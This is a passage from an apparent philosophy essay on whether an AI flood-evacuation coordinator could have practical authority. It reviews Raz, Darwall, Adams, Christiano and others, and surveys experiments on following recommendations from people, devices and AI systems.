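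Darwall's account may still allow the service's instructions to have authority. He says that differences in authority are justified if no one could reasonably reject them. Residents could hardly reasonably reject a single source of instructions during a flood when the alternative is a jam at the junction. So the results that Darwall excluded might still matter, because they affect whether people could reasonably reject an arrangement. The greater obstacle is that he thinks people who make demands on each other must share a basic responsibility as free and rational agents. Unless the service itself could be accountable to the residents, the authority would have to belong to someone behind it, such as its operator.

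### The infallible adviser

Himma (2007) had already attacked Raz's thesis with a more extreme case. He imagines an adviser who is never wrong about morality and always tells people to do what it requires. People ought to do everything this adviser says, but only because morality already requires it. Himma concludes that even perfect reliability would not create a duty to obey.

Coordination looks like an exception, because nobody has a duty to drive on the right until something establishes that everyone will. Himma agrees that an authority's directive can change people's reasons in such cases. But he thinks the directive's source matters only because other people do what it says. In his view, a driver on the wrong side does wrong because she endangers those people, not because she disobeys the source.

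The evacuation example supports Himma, since Sam would have the same duty if everyone had gone north out of old habit. Himma's argument shows that getting everyone onto one road is not enough to establish authority. It leaves open whether people can acquire a duty by accepting a source's decisions in advance, as Finnis's harder problems require.

Himma allows that it can be prudent to defer completely to someone with far better judgment. An ordinary patient may gain little by second-guessing a competent doctor, although Himma notes that many people with serious illnesses do well to check their doctors' advice against recent research. The gap between people and a very capable AI system might someday be large enough to make deference sensible on many subjects. But a doctor who deserves complete deference still has no right to rule her patients, and Himma would say the same about the AI system.

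He also asks what would entitle an authority to punish disobedience. If a neighbour's child steals from me, she has wronged me, but I normally may not punish her. Her parents may, and Himma thinks this is because she owes them obedience. Suppose the flood service locked Sam out of the shelter for a night because he had driven south. Sam may have wronged Nora, but it would not follow that the service was entitled to punish him. Closing the South road before he reached it would be different, since it would prevent harm. Raz held that someone may lock up people with a dangerous disease to protect the public without exercising authority over them.

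### Roles and practices

Hershovitz (2011), in *The Role of Authority*, suggests looking for standing in the roles people occupy, such as chef, teacher and parent, which belong to larger practices. Justifying a chef's authority over her cooks requires justifying the practice of running a kitchen with a chef in charge. He argues that authority has no single function, and that being able to perform a function would not give anyone authority in any case. A customer who happened to be a better cook, for example, would have no authority to give orders in the kitchen.

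This explains why the captain of a sinking ship seems to have something that a loud passenger lacks, even when the crew would follow either of them. The captain's role comes with training, duties and limits that existed before the emergency. In *The Authority of Law*, also from 2011, Hershovitz suggests that the point of authority may be to create relationships in which people are accountable to one another, rather than to help them act on their reasons. If so, part of the purpose of the captain's authority may be to make him answer for his orders.

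On the evening of the first flood, the service has no role of this kind. After ten floods it might, if the town had come to treat naming the road as the service's job and had settled what the service must do and who can correct it. So Hershovitz's account does not permanently rule out authority for a coordinator that nobody appointed. But a practice is not justified just because it exists. The town could slip into letting the service decide who gets a place in the shelter because it already named the road, and residents could still ask whether that was a good way to run a shelter.

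### Adams's four conditions

In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority* (2018), Adams tries to say exactly what relation an authority needs to have with its subjects, starting from what happens when one person commands another. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing gives drivers a duty to stop. A traffic officer who orders them to stop also asks them to do it because she says so. She puts herself above them in that matter, and they make themselves vulnerable to her judgment. This is why smokers take offence when a stranger tells them to put out their cigarettes, even if the stranger is right about their health.

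Whether the flood service needs standing may therefore depend on what it claims. If its message means only that everyone is being told to go north, it gives residents information and leaves them to decide. If it means that they must go north because the service says so, it demands deference. Adams argues that such a demand is justified only if it meets four conditions.

The duty condition is that the subject must already have a duty important enough to override her right to decide for herself. Drivers have a duty not to trap other people at the junction, so the choice of road meets this condition. The choice of what to pack meets it only if it slows down the others. An order to leave would not bind an adult who lived alone and chose to stay, if her staying put nobody else at risk, including rescuers. Adams thinks that personal trainers lack practical authority because their clients have no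 prior duty to exercise.

The precedence condition requires that the subject be more likely to fulfil her duty by following the commands than by using her own judgment. This is essentially Raz's thesis, limited to duties. Adams lists coordination as one way to satisfy it, but one of his examples suggests that a need to coordinate is not always enough. Two friends out hiking find some badly injured people. If one friend is a doctor, the other should do as she says. If neither knows any medicine, they still need to coordinate, but Adams thinks that neither can take command. This case seems to differ from the flood because the friends can talk to each other and either could lead equally well. The service meets the condition because residents cannot confer and no other source reaches them all. If the radio station could reach them too, the case would be more like that of the two hikers.

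The acceptance condition requires an authority to understand that it has authority and to accept responsibility for the results. This is the condition the flood service is most likely to fail. If the app's terms of use disclaim the company's liability for anything that happens to people who follow its directions, the company is asking for deference while refusing the responsibility that Adams thinks must come with it. A route-finding program that doesn't understand what it is asking of people would itself fail the condition.

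Adams considers the objection that someone can be an authority without accepting responsibility, even if accepting it would make them a better one. He answers that parents who abuse their children lose their parental powers, and that authority similarly depends on accepting a minimum of responsibility. The comparison supports only part of his condition. Parents lose their powers because of how they treat their children, and a parent who looked after a child well without reflecting on the role would presumably keep those powers. If conduct is what matters, an AI system that reliably behaved like a responsible commander might qualify for authority, whatever it understood.

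The trustworthiness condition requires competence and a commitment to the right reasons, in proportion to how much subjects have at stake. Adams changes the hiking case so that the doctor mainly wants to study the injuries. Her companion should then check her instructions rather than defer to them, even if she is highly skilled. A flood service that chose roads partly to collect data on how crowds move would fail the condition for the same reason. Because residents entrust it with their lives, the service would also need a stronger record than an app that helps friends pick a restaurant.

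Adams says institutions can meet these conditions through their design. A government can show its commitment to the right reasons through a constitution, public justifications and ways of holding officials to account, even if some officials are not personally trustworthy. The flood service and its operator might likewise qualify together when neither would alone. On his account, the service would lack authority without such arrangements, but residents might still have to go north. Similarly, he says that if a government ignores its responsibilities, its rules on storing industrial chemicals may still be a good guide to what is safe, and people may have to follow them for that reason.

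Adams does not go as far as Darwall, because he denies that people must owe their deference to the authority that has standing to demand it. If Sam disobeyed a service that met all four conditions, he would fail in a duty but would not necessarily wrong the service.

### When deciding for oneself matters more

In addition to his test, Raz required in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) that the matter be one on which it is more important to decide correctly than to decide for oneself. Philosophers call this the independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could direct a man called Alf to better friends than he would choose. Alf should still choose his own friends.

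Raz's condition hardly protects residents from an order to go north, because few people value choosing their own evacuation route. But it would matter if the service told a man to leave his elderly mother behind because she refused to go. Even if the service correctly predicted that he would later agree it was right, he could reasonably insist that the decision was his. The condition also limits a coordinator that gradually takes over people's timetables, since each change might save them time but leave them less say over how they live. Adams thinks the condition is still too weak, because it depends on whether it is desirable for people to decide for themselves, not on whether they have a right to.

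Raz added that people must be in a position to know that an authority meets his test. Star and Delmas use this to explain why hiring someone seems to matter. A stranger who has secretly collected accurate information about you might give you the same instructions as a coach you have hired, and following them would greatly improve your life. Darwall could say that only the coach has a contract with you, while Raz can say that you have good grounds for trusting only the coach. Raz's explanation implies that an AI service that had studied residents through their phones would not have authority over them while they had no way to tell that it was right about them, even if it was.

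How much people must know is disputed. Star and Delmas worry that if it is enough that people could find out, there would be authorities that nobody has reason to recognise. But if people need good evidence that each instruction is correct, they are relying on an expert's judgment, not obeying an authority. In *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, McBride (2011) finds that Raz's reply to Darwall seems to depend on two principles about knowledge. Others could drop the knowledge requirement altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of Raz's view on which an authority can reliably connect people with reasons they are unaware of.

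Sam may need to know little before he has a reason to follow the service. Its message says that everyone is getting it, but he cannot check. Let r be his confidence that this is true. He thinks Nora will go north with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.5 if it is false, so his overall estimate is 0.9r + 0.5(1 − r), or 0.5 + 0.4r. He does better by going north when this estimate is above 0.6, which requires only that r exceed 0.25. If he would lose 7 by being alone on the North road, the estimate has to exceed about 0.83, and so does r. In the milder case, he should go north even if he thinks the service is probably lying about its reach. That is a strange basis for authority, and it suggests that having a reason to comply differs from being able to recognise an authority.

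Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* (2016) argues that an expert's authority has to make up for her subjects' weaker judgment, which it cannot do if they are just as bad at judging who the experts are. Because citizens disagree about who the experts are, no expert is likely to gain general authority over all of them. The argument is weaker against a coordinator's claim to authority. People who cannot agree on who is wisest may still be able to see whose instructions everyone follows, and a coordinator needs only that to get them to act together.

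Viehoff also distinguishes being a good candidate for an office from holding it. In a legal system whose authority rests on people's need to coordinate, the powers belong to the office. If officials mistakenly appoint the second-best candidate, she has the powers rather than the best candidate. So even if a town had excellent reasons to make the service its evacuation officer, the service would have no more authority than any other well-qualified applicant until the town appointed it.

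### George and the weapons factory

The 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry defends Raz against Darwall on some points, but it also presents a case as a counterexample to his thesis. Thomas Christiano, one of the entry's two authors, had adapted the case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. The Nazis ask George to run a chemical weapons factory. George opposes them, but he accepts because he is worse at the job than anyone else they might appoint. By following their orders as best he can, he slows production more than he could in any other way. He therefore complies better with his own reasons by obeying the Nazis, so Raz's thesis seems to imply that they have authority over him.

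One response is that the Nazis have the power to impose duties on George, but that this power is not legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a distinction of this kind to Andrei Marmor and suggests that Adams's conditions could support it, since George's supervisors are neither trustworthy nor willing to accept responsibility for what they command. A firmer response, also in the entry, is that the Nazis merely change what George has reason to do and have no authority of any kind over him. On this view, authority must be part of a minimally just system of cooperation. The entry acknowledges that the dispute may be partly about words.

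They concede that even the Nazi state might have had pockets of authority, for instance over traffic. This favours coordinators, because if an evil government can have authority over which side of the road people use, a harmless flood service might have it over which road they take. But the traffic rules would have helped people cooperate on fair terms, and the rules may have been binding because of those terms rather than because the government could announce them.

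Raz's later work on normative powers points to a related gap in his thesis. He held that a person has such a power only if her having it is valuable and nothing defeats that value. The town's following one plan is clearly valuable, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the value of people's following directives differs from the value of someone's having the power to bind them. If residents would all go north on hearing a prediction that the others will, giving the service a power to bind them would achieve nothing further. Critics also doubt that the value of having a power could show that anyone has it, since the ability to move mountains would be valuable too, and no one has it.

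### Ranking above the people one directs

Another objection to the flood service is that it ranks above the residents in the matters it decides, even if it makes no mistakes and has no bad motives. Suppose it decides which neighbourhoods leave first, and its order is sensible. Some residents would have put the school first and others the hospital. The service's view of what is fair prevails over theirs because it can reach everyone and they cannot, which gives it a say that none of them has.

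This extends Christiano's argument about democracy in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008). People have to share laws and public services while disagreeing about what justice requires, and nobody can get everything he wants without someone else losing out. Christiano argues that they treat one another as equals by giving each person a vote and a fair chance to influence the discussion. Someone who disobeys the result because he prefers his own plan claims a right to decide that overrides everyone else's. People therefore have a reason to set aside their own views and accept the vote because doing so respects equality, not because the majority has any special wisdom.

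Christiano bases this on equal concern for people's interests. He thinks they have an interest in being able to see that their society treats them as equals. A policy that one group considers just will often look unjust to another, but they can all see that a fair vote treats them as equals. Other philosophers, including Viehoff in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (2014), start from equal status. On their view, being under someone else's power is objectionable in itself, even if that person is kind.

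The argument explains why the coin that Nora and Sam agreed to follow is less troubling than the service, even though the coin coordinated them just as well. The result of a toss doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about who should get the better outcome, and neither of them controls it. If the service publicly tossed a coin between two adequate roads, or counted one vote from each phone and announced the result, much of the objection would disappear. The service would still coordinate everyone, but its judgment would no longer outrank theirs.

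The residents are equal to one another in that none of them controls the service, but the same is true of an absolute king's subjects, who are still not the king's equals. Equality among the residents is a better reply to the complaint about inequality if the service, like the river, cannot have a social rank. Unlike the river, though, the service may have an operator who can decide how it chooses. If so, the residents are under the operator's power, and the complaint applies to the company.

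### When there is no time for a vote

People who judge authority by its results can answer that some problems are too urgent to wait for everyone to have an equal say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such theories functionalist. They hold that some ends are important enough that a body may direct people without their consent if there is no other way to achieve them. Preventing a deadly jam is plausibly such an end. A resident who objected that nobody had consulted her would be asking her neighbours to risk drowning so that she could share in the decision, and concern for everyone's interests hardly supports that.

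The argument is less convincing when the coordinator has pushed aside someone else who could do the job. John Simmons imagines a state that annexes part of its neighbour's territory and then governs the people there justly. Most of us think the state had no right to annex the territory, even though it now achieves the ends that functionalists care about. Functionalists can reply that real annexations nearly always bring violence and injustice, which would explain our reaction. Anna Stilz explains it differently, arguing that institutions should reflect the judgments and priorities of the people who live under them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that her view may differ little from functionalism in practice, except perhaps when choosing between institutions that would do equally well. That could still matter in the flood, because the town would have a reason to prefer the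 mayor if the mayor's sirens worked as well as the service.

Christiano's view also leaves room for officials whom people cannot influence equally. On his account, the elected assembly has authority because of how it makes decisions, while the executive and the courts have authority mainly as instruments. The flood service could have similar authority if the town's elected council had set its task and could withdraw it.

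The town also has some control over how urgent the situation is. The river floods in spring, so the residents have the rest of the year to discuss the two roads, vote on which neighbourhoods should leave first and tell the service what to announce. On the night of the flood they would still need something that could reach everyone, but they would already have made most of the decisions that would otherwise give the service authority over them.

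## 1992 to 2026: Evidence on whose plans people follow

So far, the example of the flooded town has assumed that the residents go north. Schelling tried his puzzles on acquaintances, but most of the philosophers after him assumed that people would follow the captain, Foghorn, or the service. Economists and psychologists have since tested this assumption on volunteers. They give people a problem they can solve by acting together, suggest a solution, and count how many follow the suggestion when they are free to ignore it.

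These experiments measure de facto authority at most. Economists sometimes use "authority" in this sense. Mailath and Postlewaite's *Sources of authority* defines a leader as having authority over what someone does whenever that person does as the leader says. By that definition, Foghorn has authority as soon as the crowd moves, a conclusion Edmundson and Estlund both denied. If 90 per cent of people followed a machine, we would know a good deal about its power but nothing about whether it had a right to direct them. The figure would still matter to a coordination account, since Finnis and Raz both require a ruler whom people will in fact follow.

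### When the players agree

Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992), in *Credible assignments in coordination games*, tested what happens when a message assigns each player a part. In one game, the possible solutions were equally good, and in another, the players agreed on which was best. The legal scholars McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, cite this work among several experiments showing that recommendations are powerful when players' interests don't conflict.

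A follow-up, *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, used a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who goes after it without the other gets nothing, so the hare is safer. Most players failed to reach the better outcome when nobody assigned it to them, but most always reached it when somebody did. It made no difference whether the assignment was common knowledge (everyone knew it, knew that everyone knew it, and so on) or almost common knowledge. This is encouraging for the flood service, because a message sent to several thousand phones will never be perfectly common knowledge.

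Some coordination problems are much harder to solve. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, studied a game in which a group's reward depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, so any effort above that level is wasted. They made the reward for coordinating small compared with the loss from a mismatch. Without a leader, the groups settled at the worst of the possible outcomes. As with Lewis's millionaire, though on a smaller scale, one doubtful member is enough to make everyone else's contribution pointless. To get such a group to work harder, a leader has to persuade every member that all the others have been persuaded to do so.

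A message is also less effective when people would rather not do their part even if the others do theirs. In a public goods game, each player can put money into a pot that benefits the whole group, but each ends up richer by keeping it, so telling one player that the others will contribute doesn't help much. *Credible assignments can improve efficiency in laboratory public goods games* (2005) tested non-binding assignments in a modified game of this kind and found it difficult to get groups of four to follow an assignment to the outcome that would have been best for them all.

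### A spinner and two kinds of leader

McAdams and Nadler tested whether a message alone could settle a dispute that one side has to lose, unlike an evacuation, where people mostly want the same thing. They used the Hawk/Dove game, also called Chicken, which resembles two drivers reaching a crossroads at the same moment. Each player either insists or yields. If both yield, each gets $1. If only one yields, that player gets nothing and the other gets $2. If both insist, each loses $1.

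The researchers recruited 103 undergraduates, eight of whom served as leaders. The others played about nine rounds each and never met the same opponent twice. In the control sessions, players received no message. In other sessions, the experimenter spun a spinner in full view before each round, and it pointed to one of the two outcomes in which one player insists and the other yields. In still other sessions, a student leader wrote the recommendation on a blackboard. The researchers chose this leader by random draw in some sessions and by the best score on a quiz about a recent state election in others.

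The researchers secretly told the student leaders what to write, using the same random order the spinner had produced, and paid the leaders according to how many pairs followed it. So the advice was equally arbitrary in every session, and only its apparent source varied. In the instructions, the researchers told players they were entirely free to ignore the advice.

In the control sessions, players chose what the message would have recommended 51 per cent of the time, roughly the rate expected by chance. In the other sessions, players followed the spinner 65 per cent of the time, the leader chosen by ticket 74 per cent, and the leader chosen by quiz 76 per cent.

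The spinner worked even though each spin required one of the two players to accept nothing. That player might still have reason to comply. Suppose the spinner assigns Nora to insist and Sam to yield, and let h be Sam's estimate of the chance that Nora will insist. Yielding is then worth 1 − h to him and insisting is worth 2 − 3h, so he should yield whenever h is above one half. The same threshold applies to Nora's estimate of the chance that Sam will yield, so either player does better by following the spinner if they expect the other to follow it more often than not.

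The comparison between the spinner and the leaders is less clear. The spinner's effect differed significantly from the quiz winner's (p = 0.04) but not from the randomly chosen student's (p = 0.13), and the two leaders' effects were practically indistinguishable. Each condition also had only two sessions of 10 to 14 people, and players in the same session could pick up one another's habits. The study therefore gives good evidence that pointing to a solution is enough to influence people's choices, but weaker evidence that they care who or what points to it. McAdams and Nadler think a stronger kind of legitimacy than winning a quiz might have made more difference. That is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

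After the last round, the players rated their opponents' fairness on a scale from 1 to 7, giving an average of 5.3 to those who followed the recommendation and 4.5 to those who didn't. They minded most when an opponent insisted after the message had told him to yield. This gives some support to Lewis's view that people come to hold one another to a pattern they rely on, since the ratings differed even though the pattern was less than an hour old and sometimes came from a cardboard spinner. But the researchers asked only about unfairness to the other player, not whether an opponent had wronged the spinner, which presumably no player would have claimed.

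In a later article, *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, McAdams and Nadler reported two more experiments that held sanctions and legitimacy constant. They argue that law can influence people simply by making one outcome salient, in addition to its effects through punishment or respect. If they are right, a spinner could get some of the obedience that governments get, so obedience to a government is poor evidence that people accept its right to rule.

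### Good advice and bad advice

A player who follows the spinner at least avoids a clash. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) tested whether people would also follow recommendations that made them worse off. Their 192 volunteers played another version of Chicken. If both players insisted, they got nothing. If only one insisted, that player got 9 and the other got 3. If both yielded, they got 7 each. Everyone played 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without.

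Each player saw only her own recommendation. But the researchers publicly announced the odds a computer used to draw the recommendations, and they varied those odds between groups. The table gives the average payoff if both players always followed their recommendations, and how often players actually followed them. The last column gives the rate that Duffy and Feltovich would expect if players ignored the recommendations and randomised as game theory predicts.

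| Recommendations | What the computer suggested | Payoff if both follow | Followed | Expected if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Good" | One insists and the other yields (two-thirds of the time), or both yield (one-third) | 6.3 | 73% | 53% |
| "Nash" | One insists and the other yields (always) | 6.0 | 67% | 50% |
| "Bad" | One insists and the other yields (four-fifths), or both insist (one-fifth) | 4.8 | 54% | 48% |
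| "Very good" | Both yield (four-fifths), or one insists and the other yields (one-fifth) | 6.8 | 60% | 58% |

Nora should follow even the bad recommendations if she expects Sam to follow his. If the computer tells her to insist, there is a one-third chance that it has told Sam to insist as well, so insisting is worth 6 to her on average and yielding about 5.7. If it tells her to yield, it must have told Sam to insist, and yielding gets her 3 instead of nothing. Yet players' choices matched the bad recommendations barely more often than they would have if players had ignored them. By the last five rounds the rate was 53 per cent, while for the good recommendations it had risen to 76 per cent.

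Players who ignored the recommendations and randomised would have averaged 5.4 each, more than the 4.8 they could expect from following the bad scheme, and players seem to have noticed this. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that people typically follow recommendations only if each player does best by following when the other does, and the scheme leaves them better off than they could be without it.

The very good recommendations failed for a different reason. They would have given both players the highest payoff of all, but a player told to yield could usually gain by insisting instead. If Sam follows his instructions, Nora gets about 6.6 by yielding and 8 by insisting. Compliance fell to 51 per cent in the last five rounds. This is also some evidence that the students weren't just trying to please the experimenters, because then they should have followed these recommendations as readily as the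 good ones.

These results bear on the coordinator that sends a whole town along the slower of two roads. Like the town's residents, Duffy and Feltovich's players each did best by following if the others followed, yet they mostly stopped cooperating. But the players knew the odds and the payoffs, so they could work out that the scheme was a poor one, while the residents did not know how long the other road would have taken. People may well refuse a coordinator they can see is bad, but the experiment gives no reason to expect them to refuse one whose failures are hidden.

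Even the good recommendations achieved little. Both members of a pair followed them only 53 per cent of the time, and players averaged 5.44 with them and 5.39 without any, a difference too small to mean anything. *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (Cason and Sharma, 2006) reports better results from an experiment with slightly different payoffs. According to Duffy and Feltovich, players in that experiment followed private recommendations about 80 per cent of the time and earned well above what they would have made by randomising. Players mostly followed even more often in variations that included opponents programmed always to obey, so some of the disobedience came from people who were willing to follow but doubted that the other person would.

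A coordinator can try to reduce that doubt by building a track record. Weber and his coauthors (2019) set up a joint venture in which only the leader knew how profitable an investment would be. Each person's investment made the others' more valuable, and the leader often stood to gain more than the followers. Leaders sometimes didn't recommend investments that might have been profitable, because followers were then more likely to trust the next recommendation. Wanting people to follow later recommendations can therefore restrain a coordinator.

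A record of obedience can be a misleading measure of influence. Mailath and Postlewaite study a leader who has to choose between giving good recommendations and giving ones that people will follow. A service that recommended the North road only on evenings when everyone was about to take it anyway would have a perfect record of obedience and no influence. To measure its influence, we would need to know what people would have done without the recommendation. A control group would show this, but one is rarely available outside a laboratory.

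### Whether it matters who is asking

In McAdams and Nadler's study, a mechanical device did nearly as well as a person. Levy, Padgitt and colleagues (2011) found a much larger difference between human and computer leaders in *Leadership, cheap talk and really cheap talk*. Their volunteers played a public goods game in which a leader suggested how much to contribute. A human leader's suggestion became an upper limit on what group members gave, but an identical suggestion from a computer had no effect on their decisions. Levy and colleagues take this to support the view that only human leaders can establish norms that make a group better off.

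"Uniquely" seems too strong for one experiment with the computers of 2011, which could display a number but not explain it or answer questions. The difference between the games may matter more than the difference between the machines. In Chicken, a player who thinks the other will follow the spinner has a selfish reason to follow it. In a public goods game he has none, so he needs some other reason to follow the suggestion, perhaps a feeling that he would otherwise be letting somebody down. People may well feel this about a person and not about a computer. If so, a machine would be a good coordinator in the flood, where everyone wants some plan to succeed, but a poor one when its plan required sacrifices that people could quietly avoid.

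How a rule came about can matter as much as who announces it. McAdams and Nadler describe an experiment by Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld in which groups of three played a public goods game and could vote for a small penalty on those who gave nothing. The penalty was too small to make giving pay, yet in groups that had voted for it, people gave three times as much as they did with no penalty or with the same penalty imposed from outside. This may be because people respect rules they have made for themselves, but McAdams and Nadler point out a simpler possibility, that the vote worked as another kind of signal. Somebody who votes to penalise people for withholding money has in effect announced that he doesn't plan to withhold any, which can reassure those who will give if others do.

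*Institutional Sources of Legitimate Authority* (Dickson, Gordon and Huber, 2015) came closer to measuring support for an authority as such. Its volunteers also decided how much to contribute to a public good. An "authority" could then pick out one "citizen" for punishment, and the remaining citizens chose whether to help or hinder. Because they were not the ones facing punishment, their choice gives some sign of whether they thought the authority was acting properly. Their choice depended on how the authority was paid. According to a summary of the study, when citizens could see how the authority made its decisions, they regarded one on a fixed salary as more legitimate than one that profited personally from the penalties, even after allowing for what each side stood to gain.

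This is the best evidence here that people respond to something other than effectiveness. The authority had the same power to punish under both arrangements, but people still cared whether it used that power for itself. An operator that earned money from the flood service's choice of road might lose cooperation in the same way if residents found out. But the experiment shows what makes people regard an authority as legitimate, and they can be wrong about whether it is. Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2022), in *Identifying legitimacy*, also warn that the effect on compliance is hard to isolate, because whatever changes people's inner motives to obey usually changes their other motives too.

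People also judge authorities by what they punish. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* describes an experiment with more than 500 participants. Some read about a punished act that they tended to approve of, and others read about one that they condemned. Those who approved of the act thought less of the authority that punished it and were less willing to obey it in future. A coordinator that never had to enforce an unpopular rule might therefore keep people's goodwill longer than a government that did, even though it deserved that goodwill no more than the government.

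In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that many people would give a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks when an experimenter told them to. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity*, argue that people who do terrible things on instruction may identify with the authority and accept its view that the acts are virtuous. They reject the common reading that people obey anyone who looks official. If they are right, people's willingness to follow a machine's instructions to do something serious could depend on whether they share the purposes of whoever runs it. A resident hardly needs to identify with the flood service to take the North road, but she might need to if it told her to turn other families away from a full shelter.

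### Robots, chatbots and a self-fulfilling prediction

One experiment closely resembles the evacuation case. In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a robot lead people to a room, then set off a fire alarm and filled the corridor with artificial smoke. The robot directed them towards an exit they had not used before. All 26 participants followed it, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up trials the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

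The participants' remarkable obedience had little to do with coordination. They had no crowd to keep up with and nobody to meet, so their only reason to go where the robot pointed was a belief that it knew the way out. The experiment therefore suggests that frightened people may give a machine theoretical authority, trusting it as an expert without good reason. This could make a flood service more powerful than Schelling's theory implies. Residents might go north because they expect others to, and also because they wrongly believe the service has information about the road.

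*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyses data from 2022 in which people stated a belief, received advice labelled as coming from a human or an AI, and then stated their belief again. Advice changed people's beliefs in similar ways under either label. But these people were judging what was true and had nobody to coordinate with, and revising a belief about a fact is very different from following an instruction.

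In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) study obedience by giving people arbitrary rules and attributing them either to ChatGPT or to a fellow human. Someone who follows a pointless rule can't be doing so because its author knows best, so the design separates obedience from trust in an expert, which Robinette's fire alarm study could not do. People might still comply out of habit or politeness.

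Neither design shows whether an AI's plan can become the one that everyone expects everyone else to follow. Testing this requires comparing advice people know they share with advice they receive alone. *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets* (2025) describes a preregistered experiment that makes this comparison. Some participants in a market game receive algorithmic advice that goes to everybody, and others receive advice meant only for them. Only shared advice can act as a focal point, so anyone who follows private advice must have some other motive, such as trust in the algorithm. The experiment also includes biased advice, to test whether an algorithm can nudge competing sellers towards something like price-fixing without any agreement between them. If it can, that would be a good example of coordination that benefits the people coordinated and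 harms everyone else.

An AI system's prediction can also help bring about what it predicts. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports experiments based on Newcomb's problem, in which a person may take one box, whose contents depend on a prediction of her choice, or take both that box and a guaranteed reward. The box holds a larger prize if the predictor expected her to take only the box. In the first study, of 200 participants, people were more likely to give up the guaranteed reward when they thought an AI, rather than a random device, had made the prediction. In a second study, participants thought the AI could predict their choices, whichever option they took, but did not think the random device could.

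In a later study, the supposed AI made the same prediction in all five rounds. Of the 201 participants, 100 faced one that always predicted they would take a single box, and they kept taking one box at a steady rate. The other 101 faced one that always predicted they would take both, and they gradually shifted to taking both, so the fixed prediction looked more accurate as they adapted to it. There was no second player, so this was not a coordination game, but the result bears on such games. If each resident believes that the service can foresee where the others will drive, its forecast that everyone will go north may work as well as an instruction, and perhaps better, because people are not prompted to ask what right the service has to give orders.

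Other evidence suggests that people coordinate less well when a machine takes a person's place. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five standard two-player games, including a stag hunt and a simple coordination game. In some pairs, ChatGPT made one player's decisions, though that player still bore the consequences. The other player was then less fair, less trusting and less cooperative, and the pair coordinated less often. This is some evidence against the idea that AI systems will be natural coordinators. However, ChatGPT was playing for one person, not proposing a plan that both players could see. Someone who is unsure how ChatGPT will play might still be quite sure that the other person has read the same message.

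In *Coordination and Leadership*, Bigoni and Paoli (2026) registered an experiment in which leaders can send a message written by AI. The group plays a one-shot game whose outcome depends on the lowest effort any member makes, as in Dong and colleagues' study. The leader writes a short appeal to the others, then sees ChatGPT's version and decides which to send. The followers learn which version they received. Any difference between the groups will need careful interpretation, because leaders who write badly have more reason to use ChatGPT, and followers may take its use as a sign that their leader didn't make an effort. Whichever version is sent, a person remains in charge, and ChatGPT supplies only the wording.

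Theory has advanced faster than experiment. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) analyses populations in which each AI system guides many clients through many simultaneous games, so the real contest is between a few AI systems rather than the people who appear to be playing. It focuses on clients who follow instructions, as a baseline for what such guidance could achieve. This is a reasonable starting point for a theory, but in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, even the most successful recommendations failed to persuade people about a quarter of the time, and the unsuccessful ones persuaded almost no one.

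### Systems already in use

Navigation apps direct far more people than any experiment does, without any claim to a right to direct them. In January 2018 the town of Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 of its streets to non-residents at rush hour, because apps had been sending commuters through them to avoid the queues for the George Washington Bridge. The drivers could have ignored these directions without penalty. An app gives different drivers different routes, and each driver accepts hers because she expects it to be quicker. She doesn't need other drivers to take the same route, and if anything would prefer that they didn't, so the route is not a focal point.

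The app nevertheless arranged the traffic of a whole district, and the people who lived on the side streets had no say in it until they got one through the town council. This fits Green's worry about coordinators better than Schelling's theory, since the users were content and the burden fell on people outside the scheme.

Ride-hailing companies use similar software to manage workers, telling drivers where to go and setting the price of each trip. Drivers lose money if they don't comply, so their compliance shouldn't be treated as deference. They have also found ways round the software. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport would all switch off their apps at once. The software would detect a shortage of cars and raise fares, and the drivers would then switch their apps back on. They could do this because they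 were in the same car park and could talk to each other, unlike evacuees in separate cars with only the service's messages to go by.

Opinion surveys measure whether people approve of an arrangement, which is different from whether they would obey it. In 2021, before chatbots were in general use, IE University in Madrid found that 51 per cent of Europeans favoured giving some seats in their national parliament to an algorithm. In China 75 per cent supported the idea, while 60 per cent of Americans opposed it. These answers may reflect people's views of politicians more than their views of algorithms. The idea also leaves out who would write the algorithm and whether anybody could vote it out, which are among the things people would most want to know before agreeing.

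Albania came close to giving an AI authority in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement. He said it would make government contracts free of corruption. Diella had previously been a virtual assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain documents. The appointment decree made Rama responsible for setting up the virtual minister and for how it worked. A company that loses a contract under this system has to accept the result because the Albanian state backs it, as it did before. Diella may prove fairer than the officials who used to award the contracts, but its position depends on a human government that people already obeyed.

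## 2022 to 2026: The argument applied to an AI coordinator

Diella's decisions bind companies because the Albanian state backs them. No state backs the flood service, so any authority it has must come from its ability to get people onto one road. The argument that this ability could be enough to give it authority has three premises.

1. Whoever can in fact settle a community's coordination problems presumptively has authority over it.
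2. This criterion does not require the coordinator to be appointed, to know more than other people, or to be human.
3. An AI system could become the one able to settle a community's coordination problems.
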